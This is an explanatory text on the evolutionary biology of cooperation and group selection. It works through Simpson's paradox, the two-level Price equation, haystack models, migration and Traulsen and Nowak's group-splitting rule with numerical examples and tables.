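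Simpson's paradox is a pattern that appears in every part of a population but vanishes or reverses in the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger proportion of patients died in Italy than in China, although the proportion was larger in China within every age group. Italy's patients were older on average, and older patients were more likely to die.

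The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson applied the idea to altruism in *Unto Others* (1998). In their example, reproduced in Gildenhuys (2003), *The Evolution of Altruism*, two groups of 100 contain 20 and 80 altruists, the baseline is 10 offspring, b is 5 and c is 1. The altruists' share falls from 20% to 18.4% in one group and from 80% to 78.7% in the other, but rises from 50% to 51.6% overall. The gain is smaller than in the groups of ten, partly because the game's payoffs are smaller relative to a baseline of 10 than to a baseline of 2. Fletcher and Zwick (2000), in *Simpson's Paradox Can Emerge from the N-Player Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same reversal in simulations, and biologists have since produced it with microbes.

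The arithmetic is not in dispute, but some authors object to calling it Simpson's paradox. Sober and Wilson compared their model to graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower acceptance rate overall but not within departments, because they tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, calls this a poor analogy. Women applicants did not cause their departments to reject more people, whereas altruists do cause their groups to grow faster. The analogy would fit better if cooperators happened to live where food was plentiful. Their numbers would then grow for a reason unrelated to cooperation, and Gardner would not count the increase as natural selection.

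### The two-level Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that measures how much of a change in a population is due to selection, and he later extended it to groups. William Hamilton adopted the extension and recalled telling Price that it had given him "a far better understanding of group selection" (quoted in ProSocial World, 2022).

For a population without groups, the equation is

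Δx = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here x is the cooperators' share, and Δx is its change over one generation. For each individual, z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and w is its number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance, Cov, is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their own averages. The covariance of w and z is positive if cooperators have more offspring on average than defectors. E denotes an average, and Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring. E(wΔz) is zero in the example because offspring copy their parents exactly.

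Now treat each group as if it were a single parent. Its z is its share of cooperators, and its Δz is the change in that share, which is not zero if defectors gain ground inside the group. Applying the equation again, this time to the members of each group, turns the average of wΔz into an average of covariances:

Δx = Cov(Wⱼ, xⱼ) + E[Cov(wⱼₖ, zⱼₖ)]

The label j refers to a group and k to an individual in it. Wⱼ is the average relative fitness in group j, and xⱼ is the share of cooperators there. Cov(Wⱼ, xⱼ) measures between-group selection, and it is positive if groups with more cooperators have more offspring per member. The other term measures within-group selection by averaging, over all groups, the covariance between fitness and strategy inside each group.

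In the example, individuals average 6 offspring across the population, 8.4 in group A and 3.6 in group B, so the groups' relative fitnesses are 1.4 and 0.6. Group A is 0.4 above the average relative fitness and 0.3 above the average share of cooperators, and group B is below both averages by the same amounts. Multiplying the two differences gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for each group, so between-group selection, the average of these products, is +0.120.

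In both groups, a cooperator has 2 fewer offspring than a defector, a difference of 2/6 in relative fitness. The covariance within each group is this difference times the group's shares of cooperators and defectors, or −(2/6) × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.053. Adding the between-group term of 0.120 gives +0.067, which is the rise in cooperators from 50% to 56.7%.

The within-group term also weights each group's change by its output. The cooperators' share fell by 3.8 points in group A and 8.9 points in group B, but the two losses are equal after multiplying them by the groups' relative fitnesses of 1.4 and 0.6.

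*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) shows that one can repeat the expansion for subgroups within groups, or for parts within individuals. If groups differ in size, larger groups must count for more. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies the two-level equation to simulated groups that share resources, and weights the groups by size so that the two terms add up exactly to total selection.

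The Price equation is always true because it follows from definitions, so it cannot predict what will happen. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) describes critics who compare it to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs exactly that information, and that biologists likewise need a general definition of selection.

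The between-group term can also be positive when individuals have no effect on each other. Suppose a trait gives its bearer one extra offspring, does nothing for anyone else, and is distributed like cooperation in the example. The bearers' share rises from 50% to 60%, and the equation assigns 3.6 of those 10 points to selection between groups because one group has more bearers. An alternative method, contextual analysis, tests whether a group's composition affects its members' fitness, and it would find no group selection for this trait. Gardner objects that contextual analysis treats the individual as the unit of selection throughout, so it does not measure group selection in the traditional sense.

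### Assortment

The same gain can be calculated by tracking who receives the benefits. The ten cooperators provide 90 units in all, of which 58 go to cooperators and 32 to defectors. Gildenhuys prefers this description. He argues that altruists succeed because most of their help reaches other altruists, and that no separate force of group selection is needed because the outcome can be calculated from the fitness of individuals alone.

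Let p be the share of cooperators among an average cooperator's groupmates, and let q′ be that share among an average defector's groupmates. With a baseline of 2, the two types have these average numbers of offspring:

fC = 2 − c + bp

fD = 2 + bq′

Cooperators therefore have more offspring on average if b(p − q′) > c. The difference p − q′ is r, as in Grafen's version of Hamilton's rule, so the condition is rb > c. In the example, p is 58/90 = 0.644 and q′ is 32/90 = 0.356, so r = 0.289 and rb = 2.6, well above the cost of 1. Cooperators average 6.8 offspring and defectors 5.2, a difference of rb − c = 1.6.

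The condition is exact here because each act of help adds a fixed amount to fitness, whatever others do. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) says biologists agree that the rule works in such cases. The paper also develops a Generalized Price equation for more complicated cases.

Frank describes relatedness as the fraction of all variation in a trait that lies between groups. In the example, the variance of the groups' shares is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so the fraction is 0.36. It is larger than 0.289 because it counts each individual as one of its own groupmates. In groups of n members, the same condition for cooperators to gain can be written as

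(b − c) × variance between groups > [c + b/(n − 1)] × variance within groups

Here b − c is what each cooperator adds to its group's total output, and c + b/(n − 1) is how much lower a cooperator's payoff is than a defector's in the same group. The two sides are 8 × 0.09 = 0.72 and 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. Dividing each by the average fitness, 6, gives the two terms of the Price equation again.

The outcome depends heavily on how unevenly cooperators are split between the groups. The table shows every way of dividing ten cooperators and ten defectors into two groups of ten, with the probability of each split if individuals are assigned at random.

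| Cooperators in the two groups | r | Cooperators' share afterwards | Probability at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.000 | 83.3% | 0.001% |
| 9 and 1 | 0.600 | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| 8 and 2 | 0.289 | 56.7% | 2.2% |
| 7 and 3 | 0.067 | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| 6 and 4 | −0.067 | 43.3% | 47.7% |
| 5 and 5 | −0.111 | 41.7% | 34.4% |

With b = 9 and c = 1, cooperators gain if r is above 1/9, which requires at least 8 of the 10 cooperators to be in the same group. Random assignment produces such a split about 2.3% of the time, too rarely to offset the losses from more even splits. Averaged over all possible splits, the cooperators' share falls to 43.9%, exactly as it would if the 20 individuals formed a single well-mixed population.

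### Random groups and weak altruism

The same holds for a large population that forms many groups at random. Cooperators and defectors then have, on average, the same proportion of cooperators among their groupmates, so r is zero and cooperators do worse than defectors by c. In random groups of ten with half the population cooperating, between-group selection adds 3.3 percentage points to the cooperators' share and within-group selection takes away 7.5, so the share falls to 45.8%. Random differences between groups help cooperators, but not enough to offset their disadvantage within groups if the benefit goes only to others.

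The result changes if the giver shares the benefit. David Sloan Wilson (1976), in *A Theory of Group Selection*, presents a model he had published the year before, in which individuals spend part of their lives in small "trait groups" and then mix in a larger breeding population. A caterpillar, for instance, feeds on one or a few plants, but the butterfly it becomes flies over whole fields. A trait changes its bearer's fitness by d and that of each groupmate by g. For groups of ten, the condition for the trait to spread depends on how the two types are distributed:

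| Distribution of the two types | The trait spreads if |
|---|---|
| Same mix in every group | d > g |
| Random | d > 0 |
| 8 and 2, as in the example | d > −2.6g |
| Each type in its own groups | d > −9g |

In the example, d is −1 and g is 1, so cooperation spreads only under the last two distributions. In random groups, any trait that gives the individual carrying it a net gain can spread, even if groupmates gain more.

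Suppose a cooperator still pays 1 but provides a benefit of 12, which all ten members share, including the cooperator. It gets back 1.2, a net gain of 0.2, while each groupmate gains 1.2. Defectors still have one more offspring than cooperators in the same group. But if groups form at random and half the population cooperates, the cooperators' share rises to 50.7% in one generation. In random groups, their share grows whenever b/n > c, where b is the total benefit, n is the group size and c is the cost. Biologists call this weak altruism, as distinct from strong altruism, which leaves the giver with a net loss.

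A weak altruist does worse than its groupmates but better than it would have done by not giving, so whether it counts as an altruist depends on the comparison. Gildenhuys objects to defining altruism by relative fitness alone, because an animal that bit off its own leg would then count as an altruist for leaving its competitors better off by comparison. Wilson thought the whole controversy had focused too much on altruism. He considered it more important whether populations come to maximize their collective fitness, by selfish or altruistic means.

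Wilson also looked for ways in which groups could differ more than they would under random assignment. In one example, egg-laying insects settle at random and their larvae mix within each site. If two females each lay five eggs at a site, four of every larva's nine groupmates are its siblings, so r is 4/9 and even strong altruism can spread. The assortment comes entirely from shared parentage. Wilson did not regard this as kin selection in the traditional sense, but in the conclusions to his thesis he accepted that his model, at its strongest, was conceptually the same as kin selection.

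Wilson also suggested that animals' patchy distributions could favour strong altruism. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, call this a mistake that others soon corrected. Strong altruism in such models requires altruists to group with other altruists, and a patchy habitat can crowd altruists and non-altruists together equally.

Fontanari and Santos found an exception that depends on how organisms reproduce. In their model, individuals form random groups, and each group contributes offspring to a common pool in proportion to its members' total fitness. Strong altruism always dies out if each offspring has one parent, but it can spread if each offspring must have two different parents from the same group. In groups of two, for example, both members are parents of every offspring, so a defector cannot outbreed its partner. There is then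 no selection within groups, and pairs with more cooperators still have more offspring. In larger groups, cooperation is the only stable outcome if its cost is small and the benefit it produces is large.

### When groups stay apart

In Wilson's model, the altruists' gain lasts because the groups break up and their members mix. He wrote that altruists would quickly disappear if the groups stayed isolated. To see how this happens in the two-group example, suppose that groups A and B never exchange members and can grow without limit, and that each cooperator's benefit of 9 is always divided among everyone else in its group.

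| Generation | Cooperators in group A | Cooperators in group B | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 76.2% | 11.1% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 73.7% | 6.8% | 64.8% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 4.1% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 68.6% | 2.4% | 67.6% |
| 10 | 47.7% | under 0.1% | 47.7% |
| 20 | 5.3% | under 0.1% | 5.3% |

The overall share of cooperators rises for three generations because group A grows much faster than group B. By then group A makes up about 95% of the population, which leaves almost no difference between groups for selection to act on. The overall share then falls as the share within group A falls. A limit on group size would end the gain sooner, because group A could no longer outgrow group B.

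Mixing resets this process, but cooperators keep gaining only if the new groups are also uneven. If the offspring form new groups each generation with r still at 0.289, the cooperators' share rises until no defectors are left. Their share falls from 56.7% to 52.9% in the next generation if the offspring form many random groups instead.

Groups that last several generations can create assortment even if their founders meet by chance. Fletcher and Zwick (2004) showed that strong altruism can increase under these conditions. For example, suppose many groups each start with two founders drawn at random from a population that is half cooperators, while b stays at 9, c at 1 and the baseline at 2. On average, out of every four pairs, one has two cooperators, two are mixed and one has two defectors.

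After one generation, the four groups contain 22 cooperators and 26 defectors. The cooperators' share has fallen to 45.8%, and it falls in the first generation whenever groups form at random. If the groups stay together for another generation, they contain 202 cooperators and 70 defectors, and the share rises to 74.3%. Most individuals now live among the descendants of their own group's founders, so cooperators mainly help other cooperators. Of the 202 cooperators, 200 come from the single group that began with two. That group has no defectors, so it does not decline as group A did, and selection within it has nothing to act on until a defector arrives.

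## How all-cooperator groups form by chance and what breaks them up

An all-cooperator group grows faster than any group with defectors, and it contains no defectors for selection to favour. Chance produces such groups often in some populations and almost never in others, mainly because group sizes differ. Each cooperator fares worse in a small group than in a large one, but small groups are far more likely to contain no defectors.

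### The two effects of group size

In a mixed group of n members, a defector's payoff is higher than a cooperator's by c + b/(n − 1), the same gap as in a well-mixed population of that size. With b = 3 and c = 1, the gap is 2 in a group of 4 and 1.05 in a group of 64. Later experiments with language-model agents also use these two sizes.

Small groups also differ more from one another. If groups form at random and a share x of the population cooperates, a group of n contains only cooperators with probability xⁿ. The variance of the cooperators' share across groups is x(1 − x)/n. With x = 0.5, the two effects look like this:

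| Group size | Defector's lead over a cooperator | Standard deviation of the cooperators' share | Chance that a group is all cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 25 points | 1 in 16 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 16 points | 1 in 1,024 |
| 64 | 1.05 | 6 points | about 5 in 10²⁰ |

If groups form at random and half the population cooperates, it would take about 18 billion billion groups of 64 to expect one without defectors. Even small groups rarely consist only of cooperators when cooperators are scarce. If 10% of the population cooperates, only 1 in 10,000 groups of four has no defectors.

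### Hamilton's temporary groups

In 1975 William Hamilton used Price's equation to work out what happens when groups form at random, last for one generation and then mix. Khan, in *Innate social aptitudes of man*, a commentary that shares its title with Hamilton's paper, goes through the steps. Between-group selection equals b − c times the variance between groups, and within-group selection equals the defector's lead times the average variance within groups. In random groups, these variances are x(1 − x)/n and x(1 − x)(n − 1)/n. Before division by average fitness, the change in the cooperators' share is therefore

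(b − c) × x(1 − x)/n − [c + b/(n − 1)] × x(1 − x)(n − 1)/n = −c × x(1 − x)

Group size does not change the total effect of selection. With b = 3, c = 1 and x = 0.5, groups of four give +0.125 from selection between groups and −0.375 from selection within them. Groups of 64 give +0.008 and −0.258, so the total is −0.25 in both cases. Small groups vary more in their share of cooperators, which exactly offsets the larger payoff gap between cooperators and defectors within them.

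Hamilton then considered groups whose members resemble each other more than they would by chance. If F is the correlation between two members of the same group, the change becomes (Fb − c) × x(1 − x), and cooperators gain if b/c > 1/F. Group size cancels out here too. Small groups therefore help cooperators only if something makes their members alike, and random assignment for a single generation does not do this.

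Group size does matter in Hamilton's model if each offspring must have two different parents from the same group. Fontanari and Santos found that strong altruism can spread in this case. With a baseline fitness of 1, cooperators can increase when rare only if c is below 1/(2n − 3), which is 0.2 in groups of four and 0.008 in groups of 64. The ratio b/c must also be very large, above 29.4 in groups of four with c = 0.1.

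At the highest cost in the model, c = 1, cooperators cannot spread when they are rare. If they begin as half the population, they take over when b/c is above about 20 in groups of four and about 52 in groups of six, so a ratio like 3 is too low in either case. Fontanari and Santos suggest that ratios above these thresholds may have existed among early replicating molecules, since enzymes can speed up reactions by many orders of magnitude.

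### Maynard Smith's haystacks

The first well-known model of groups that last longer was a reply to Wynne-Edwards. *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (Maynard Smith, 1964) examines how likely it is that selection among groups produced the restraint Wynne-Edwards described. It lists three requirements, quoted in the Histories of Ecology post *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012). Groups must be isolated for a time, because selection removes the restrained type from mixed groups. One or a few founders must start each group, or no group would consist only of the restrained type. And a group that exhausts its own food must not move straight onto its restrained neighbours' supply.

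Prosocial World's *truth and reconciliation for group selection 8 anatomy of a model* retells the haystack model, which illustrates these requirements with mice. Each haystack starts with a single fertilized female, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate across the whole population, and colonize new haystacks. The mice are either docile or aggressive, and haystacks full of docile mice produce more colonists. A founding female and her mate carry four copies of the gene for this trait between them. Maynard Smith assumed that if even one copy is the aggressive version, it replaces the docile version throughout the haystack by the time the mice leave.

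In a simplified version of such a model, two founders chosen at random start each group. If either is a defector, defectors take over the group. All-cooperator groups send out four times as many colonists as other groups. If half the population cooperates, a quarter of the groups are all cooperators. For every four cooperators that an all-cooperator group sends out, three other groups send out one defector each, so the cooperators' share rises to 4/7, or 57.1%. If 20% of the population cooperates, only 4% of the groups are all cooperators, and the share falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.96), or 14.3%.

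Cooperators increase only when they make up more than a third of the population. A cooperator leaves colonists only if its partner also cooperates. The chance of this is x, the cooperators' share of the population, and the cooperator's success is then 4, so its average success is 4x. A defector's success is 1 with another defector and 2 with a cooperator, whose place its descendants take, so its average is 1 + x. The two averages are equal when x = 1/3. If cooperators start at 50%, their share rises to 57.1%, 66.0% and 75.5% in successive cycles, but if they start at 20%, it falls to 14.3%, 7.7% and 2.3%. Cooperation is therefore stable once it is common but cannot spread when it is rare. At a share of 1%, a cooperator's average success is 0.04, compared with 1.01 for a defector.

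The number of founders changes this result drastically, even with the fourfold advantage unchanged:

| Founders per group | Cooperators spread if their share is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 76.8% |
| 4 or more | never |

In general, cooperation can be stable only if all-cooperator groups send out more than n times as many colonists as other groups, where n is the number of founders. Maynard Smith's mice carry four genes into each haystack, so all-docile haystacks would need to send out more than four times as many colonists as the others.

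When each group has one founder, every group starts out uniform, so all-cooperator groups form without luck. Plants and animals grow this way, from single cells. According to *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, complex multicellular life has evolved only in lineages whose bodies develop from one cell, because such development leaves little genetic variation among the cells for selection to act on. *The clonality window* (2025) concludes that, all else being equal, selection favours resource sharing among cells only if the members of the group are genetically identical.

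Many readers took the haystack model as evidence that group selection rarely works, but its critics considered it unfair. Gregory Pollock complained in 1989 that the model removed all variation within groups by assumption, so a single cheater turned its whole group selfish. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* argues instead that Maynard Smith chose isolation and few founders because he thought they would favour group selection. Isolation and few founders do help cooperators, but the assumption about mixed groups is severe. Prosocial World's *truth and reconciliation for group selection 9 anatomy of a model continued* calls the docile gene "as disadvantageous as it can possibly be".

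When cooperators are rare, almost all of them are in mixed groups, so whether cooperation can start depends on how those groups do. In the two-founder version, suppose a pair of defectors leaves two colonists and a mixed group leaves four, 30% of them cooperators. The mixed group's one cooperating founder then leaves 1.2 cooperators on average, which more than replaces it, so cooperation spreads even when it starts out rare.

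### Groups that last several generations

All-cooperator groups can matter even if mixed groups do not collapse at once. Fletcher and Zwick (2004), in *Strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups*, showed this for random groups that last more than one generation. In the earlier example with two founders per group, cooperators were ahead after two generations. With four founders and a smaller benefit, they take longer to get ahead.

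Suppose that groups of four form at random from a population that is half cooperators, with b = 3 and c = 1. Every individual has a baseline of one offspring and the groups can grow without limit, so a lone cooperator among defectors leaves no offspring, while each member of an all-cooperator group leaves three. The average numbers give the following shares:

| Generations since the groups formed | Cooperators in the population |
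|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 36.2% |
| 3 | 41.3% |
| 4 | 52.3% |
| 5 | 68.8% |
| 6 | 85.2% |

Cooperators lose ground if the groups mix after one, two or three generations, but they gain if the groups mix after four, and can gain again in the next round. After four generations, almost 90% of the living cooperators come from the one group in 16 that started without defectors.

Fletcher and Zwick found that cooperators can increase even when they start out rare, but groups must then stay isolated for longer. If 1% of the population cooperates, groups founded by four individuals have to stay apart for 13 generations before cooperators exceed their starting share, and by then an all-cooperator group has more than six million members. With two founders per group, five generations are enough, and an all-cooperator group has 486 members. Limits on food or space would usually stop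 a group from growing long before it reached six million, so rare cooperators need groups with very few founders or a much larger benefit from cooperation to increase.

In the same paper's model, altruists could still increase even when some individuals migrated between groups, when population growth was restricted, or when no group could consist only of altruists. All-cooperator groups are therefore an effective source of the gain but not the only one, because mixed groups with many cooperators also outgrow the others for a while.

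### Drift and random division

Founding is only one way in which a group can lose its defectors. Sewall Wright's suggestion in 1945 was that random drift could do it later, when a few cooperators happen to leave all of a group's descendants. Small groups give drift more scope, but they also have a larger gap between defectors and cooperators. The Moran process shows which effect is stronger. With b = 3, c = 1 and selection of intensity ω = 0.1, the chances that a single newcomer takes over a group are:

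| Group size | One cooperator takes over a group of defectors | One defector takes over a group of cooperators | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.4% | 32.0% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3% | 16.0% | 3.0 |
| 64 | 0.02% | 8.4% | 420 |

In small groups, drift outweighs the cooperators' larger disadvantage. A group of four passes through only three mixed stages on the way to uniformity, so selection has few chances to act. A group of 64 passes through at least 63, and although the cooperators' disadvantage at each stage is smaller, the combined effect makes their loss nearly certain. Small all-defector groups become all-cooperator groups at more than half the rate of the reverse change, while in large groups almost all the changes are from cooperation to defection.

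Drift can be enough to establish altruism if groups with fewer altruists are more likely to die out. The review *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes a proof by Eshel that, with infinitely many groups of limited size, altruism can then spread to every group, but selfishness takes over if migration is high.

Splitting a group can also separate cooperators from defectors. Suppose a group of eight divides at random into two groups of four. If it has one defector, one of the new groups must be all cooperators. With two defectors, the chance is 3/7, or 43%, because both must end up in the same half. The chance falls to 14% with three defectors and 3% with four. Splitting therefore often restores an all-cooperator group when defectors are few, but rarely does so once they have multiplied.

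Large groups lose this advantage because the same share of defectors means more of them. When a group of 128 that is one-quarter defectors divides, all 32 defectors would have to end up in the same new group to leave the other with only cooperators, which happens less than once in two billion divisions.

Simon, Ispolatov and Doebeli studied group division as a source of variation in 2024, and *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) uses the same method. Individuals can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1. When a group splits in two, on average half the members at each level of cooperation go to each new group, and a randomness factor sets how far the split departs from half. At a factor of 1, it is as if every member tossed a coin. Above 1, members with the same level of cooperation tend to leave together, as families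 might.

As long as the factor is small, the variance between the two new groups is proportional to its square. In the 2026 simulations, with groups of about 100 members, cooperation reached higher levels when division was more random. Chance alone produces little variation when groups of this size divide, so it matters a good deal whether similar individuals leave together.

### Mutation

An all-cooperator group stays uniform until a defector appears in it, which becomes more likely as the group grows. A group that grows from 4 to 324 members by tripling each generation produces 480 offspring. If one offspring in 1,000 mutates into a defector, the group has a 62% chance of reaching 324 members without one.

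The new defector harms the group gradually. With the payoffs above, a defector among cooperators has four offspring while each cooperator has three, and the descendants of one defector in a group of 324 need about 19 generations to become a majority. Cooperators can stay ahead if groups mix or split before then.

Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups that formed at random, grew for a set number of generations, and then mixed to form new groups. Without mutation, the outcome depended on whether any group started with only altruists. In one case, with 100 groups that started with eight members each, a b/c of 6, and mixing every nine generations, about 31% of initial populations included such a group. Altruism usually took over in those populations and usually died out in the others.

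They then let 1% of individuals change type in every generation, so no group stayed uniform. Altruists could still recover from their early losses, but only if the groups mixed at the right time. With b/c = 3 and four founders per group, that meant mixing every 5 to 10 generations. If the groups mixed sooner, the more cooperative ones had not yet grown large enough, and if they mixed later, selfish individuals had taken over inside them. A larger benefit widened this range, and larger founding groups narrowed it. When the groups mixed every eight generations, the altruists' share settled into a cycle between about 65% and 81%.

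Cooper and Wallace used this result to argue against Dawkins, Maynard Smith and others, who had written as if group selection could work only once a group consisted entirely of altruists. Cooper and Wallace's mutation rate of 1% is high for a gene, though plausible for mistakes in imitating behaviour. Lower rates would let all-cooperator groups last longer.

### Migration

Migration brings defectors into all-cooperator groups without any mutation. It also carries cooperators outwards, and cooperative groups can send out more migrants because they have more offspring. Pichugin, Gokhale and colleagues (2015), in *Modes of migration and multilevel selection in evolutionary multiplayer games*, asked whether this advantage is enough to favour cooperation. In their model, m groups of fixed size n exchange migrants so rarely that each group becomes all cooperators or all defectors again before the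 next migrant arrives. They compared the chance that a single cooperator's descendants take over the whole population with the chance that a single defector's do.

If migrants travel alone, selection never favours cooperators in a game of strong altruism. In the donation game, selection would favour them only if −(b − c) − mnc > 0, which is impossible. All-cooperator groups send out more migrants, but each migrant has to take over a group of defectors starting as the only cooperator, while defectors take over groups of cooperators much more easily.

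Two migrants who arrive together are less likely to be eliminated by chance than one who arrives alone. With ten groups of three and migrants arriving in pairs, cooperators are favoured if b/c is above about 5.7. If later migrants keep following the first, as ants follow a trail, the newcomers eventually replace the whole group. Cooperators are then favoured if (m − 2)(b − c) > nc, where m is the number of groups and n is the size of each group. With b = 3 and c = 1, this requires at least five groups if each has 4 members, and at least 35 if each has 64. Pichugin and colleagues note that this kind of migration is mathematically the same as one group splitting and displacing another.

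In models where whole groups displace each other, individual migration works against cooperators by making groups more alike, and in the fifth rule it adds a term that raises the required b/c. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, give relatedness within groups under weak selection as about 1/(1 + 2M), where M is the average number of migrants per group in each generation. One migrant per generation gives a relatedness of 1/3, which equals c/b when b = 3 and c = 1. With these payoffs, rare cooperators in a one-round game therefore spread only if groups receive fewer than one migrant per generation on average. For this reason, many biologists have concluded that group selection for altruism needs small, almost isolated groups.

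Schonmann and colleagues dispute that conclusion for activities that groups repeat many times, such as hunting. In their model, cooperators help in the first round and continue only if at least a fraction c/b of the group helped in the previous round. Cooperators in a group of defectors therefore lose little, while those in groups with enough cooperators gain in every round. With b = 3, c = 1 and a hundred rounds, the relatedness that rare cooperators need falls from 1/3 to about 0.11, which allows about four migrants per generation even in large groups. Chance only has to bring enough cooperators together in a few groups, and those groups can include some defectors.

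Fog (2026), in *Simulation of group selection models*, tested several mechanisms of group selection and concluded that, in humans and most other animals, selection among individuals is stronger than genetic group selection except under unrealistic conditions. For cooperators who help unconditionally, calculations of the effects of founders, drift and migration support the same conclusion unless groups are small and nearly closed. The argument that cooperation can last in larger, more open groups depends on cooperators who stop helping when too few others help.

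## The group-splitting model behind the rule b/c > 1 + n/m

Most models that combine drift, division and migration are too complicated to solve without simulation. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak wanted one they could solve by hand. They published it in 2006 as *Evolution of Cooperation by Multilevel Selection*, and Nowak took the fifth of his rules from it later that year.

### The events in one step

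The population consists of m groups, each with between one and n members. The members of a group play the donation game with each other, and an individual's payoff is its average over all its groupmates. Its fitness is 1 − ω + ω × payoff, which under weak selection has the same effect as the earlier rule, 1 + ω × payoff. Each step then runs as follows:

1. One individual reproduces. It can come from any group, and its chance of being the parent is proportional to its fitness.
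2. The offspring has its parent's strategy and joins its parent's group. If the group still has no more than n members, the step ends here.
3. If the group now has more than n members, it divides with probability s. Its members scatter at random into two new groups, and a random group in the population dies, which keeps the number of groups at m.
4. With probability 1 − s, the group does not divide, and a random member of it dies instead.

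Suppose there are three full groups of four, with b = 3, c = 1 and ω = 0.1. One group is all cooperators, one is half cooperators, and one is all defectors.

| Group | Fitness of each cooperator | Fitness of each defector | Chance that the next parent is in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cooperators | 1.1 | – | 36.7% |
| 2 cooperators, 2 defectors | 0.9 | 1.1 | 33.3% |
| 4 defectors | – | 0.9 | 30.0% |

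In the mixed group, the parent at each birth is a defector 55% of the time and a cooperator 45% of the time. But the all-cooperator group has 22% more births than the all-defector group. It also divides 22% more often, because each birth in a full group has the same chance s of making the group divide.

In this model, only individuals have payoffs and reproduce. A group's chance of dying does not depend on who is in it. Cooperative groups multiply only because their members have more offspring, so these groups exceed the maximum size and split more often. Traulsen, Shoresh and Nowak (2008), in *Analytical Results for Individual and Group Selection of Any Intensity*, sum this up as "Higher level selection emerges from lower level reproduction".

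### Deriving the rule

The model is hard to solve in general because groups of every size and mixture can exist at once, but it becomes simple if s is very small. In a group of ten, a neutral mutant that takes over the group needs 90 births on average to do so. If s is 0.001, a full group divides only about once in 1,000 births. Nearly every group is therefore full, and all cooperators or all defectors, by the time it divides. When a uniform group divides, both new groups are uniform too, and they stay that way until a new mutant appears.

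A single cooperator must then succeed twice. Its descendants must first take over its own group, and that group's descendants must then take over the whole population. Both are Moran processes, the first among n individuals and the second among m groups. The chance of taking over everything is the product of the two chances, which under weak selection are

φC = (1/n)[1 − (b + cn − c)ω/2]

ΦC = (1/m)[1 + (b − c)(m − 1)ω/2]

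φC is the chance that one cooperator takes over a group of defectors, and ΦC is the chance that one all-cooperator group takes over a population of all-defector groups. Without selection, these chances would be 1/n and 1/m, respectively.

Within its group, the cooperator's lineage has to pass through n − 1 mixed stages, and at each one a cooperator earns c + b/(n − 1) less than a defector. These differences add up to b + c(n − 1), the bracket in the first formula. Among groups there are m − 1 mixed stages, and at each one a member of an all-cooperator group earns b − c more than a member of an all-defector group. As in the one-third rule, early stages weigh more than late ones, and the factor of one half in both formulas is the average weight of a stage.

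The product is above the neutral chance, 1/(nm), under weak selection if the gains outweigh the losses:

(m − 1)(b − c) > b + c(n − 1)

This rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). With many groups, the 2 hardly matters, and the condition becomes b/c > 1 + n/m. In a large population, this simple rule amounts to m(b − c) > nc. Cooperators gain b − c at each of about m stages and lose c at each of about n stages.

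With ten groups of up to ten members, b = 3, c = 1 and ω = 0.01, the losses add up to 3 + 9 = 12 and the gains to 9 × 2 = 18. A single cooperator has a 0.094 chance of taking over its group, slightly below the neutral 0.1, and its group then has a 0.109 chance of taking over the population, slightly above neutral. The product is 0.01025, above the neutral 0.01. For a single defector in a population of cooperators, the two chances are 0.106 and 0.091, with a product of 0.00965.

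Selection therefore favours cooperators, but only slightly. About 99 of every 100 cooperating mutants still disappear. If mutations in both directions are rare and equally common, the population consists entirely of cooperators about 51.5% of the time and entirely of defectors for most of the rest.

The simple rule is too lenient when groups are few. For groups of up to ten, the two versions require these ratios:

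| Number of groups (m) | b/c must exceed 1 + n/(m − 2) | b/c must exceed 1 + n/m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.00 | 4.33 |
| 5 | 4.33 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 1.21 | 1.20 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, the simple rule requires at least six groups and the fuller one at least eight.

### Adding the two games together

Nowak also reached the simple rule another way, by writing each level of selection as a game and adding the two. The game within groups is the donation game. Groups do not play against each other, but an all-cooperator group grows as if its payoff were b − c, whatever the other groups are like, and an all-defector group as if its payoff were 0. The payoffs within groups are then multiplied by n, those between groups by m, and the results summed. With n = m = 10, b = 3 and c = 1, this gives:

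| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Within groups, cooperator | 2 | −1 |
| Within groups, defector | 3 | 0 |
| Between groups, cooperator | 2 | 2 |
| Between groups, defector | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of both, each times 10, cooperator | 40 | 10 |
| Sum of both, each times 10, defector | 30 | 0 |

In the combined game, a cooperator gets 10 more than a defector against either partner, so cooperators dominate. In general, a cooperator's lead is bm − c(m + n), which is positive if b/c > 1 + n/m. The weights n and m reflect the number of stages at each level. Under weak selection and with large n and m, the chance of taking over the population is the same as in a single well-mixed population of mn individuals playing the combined game.

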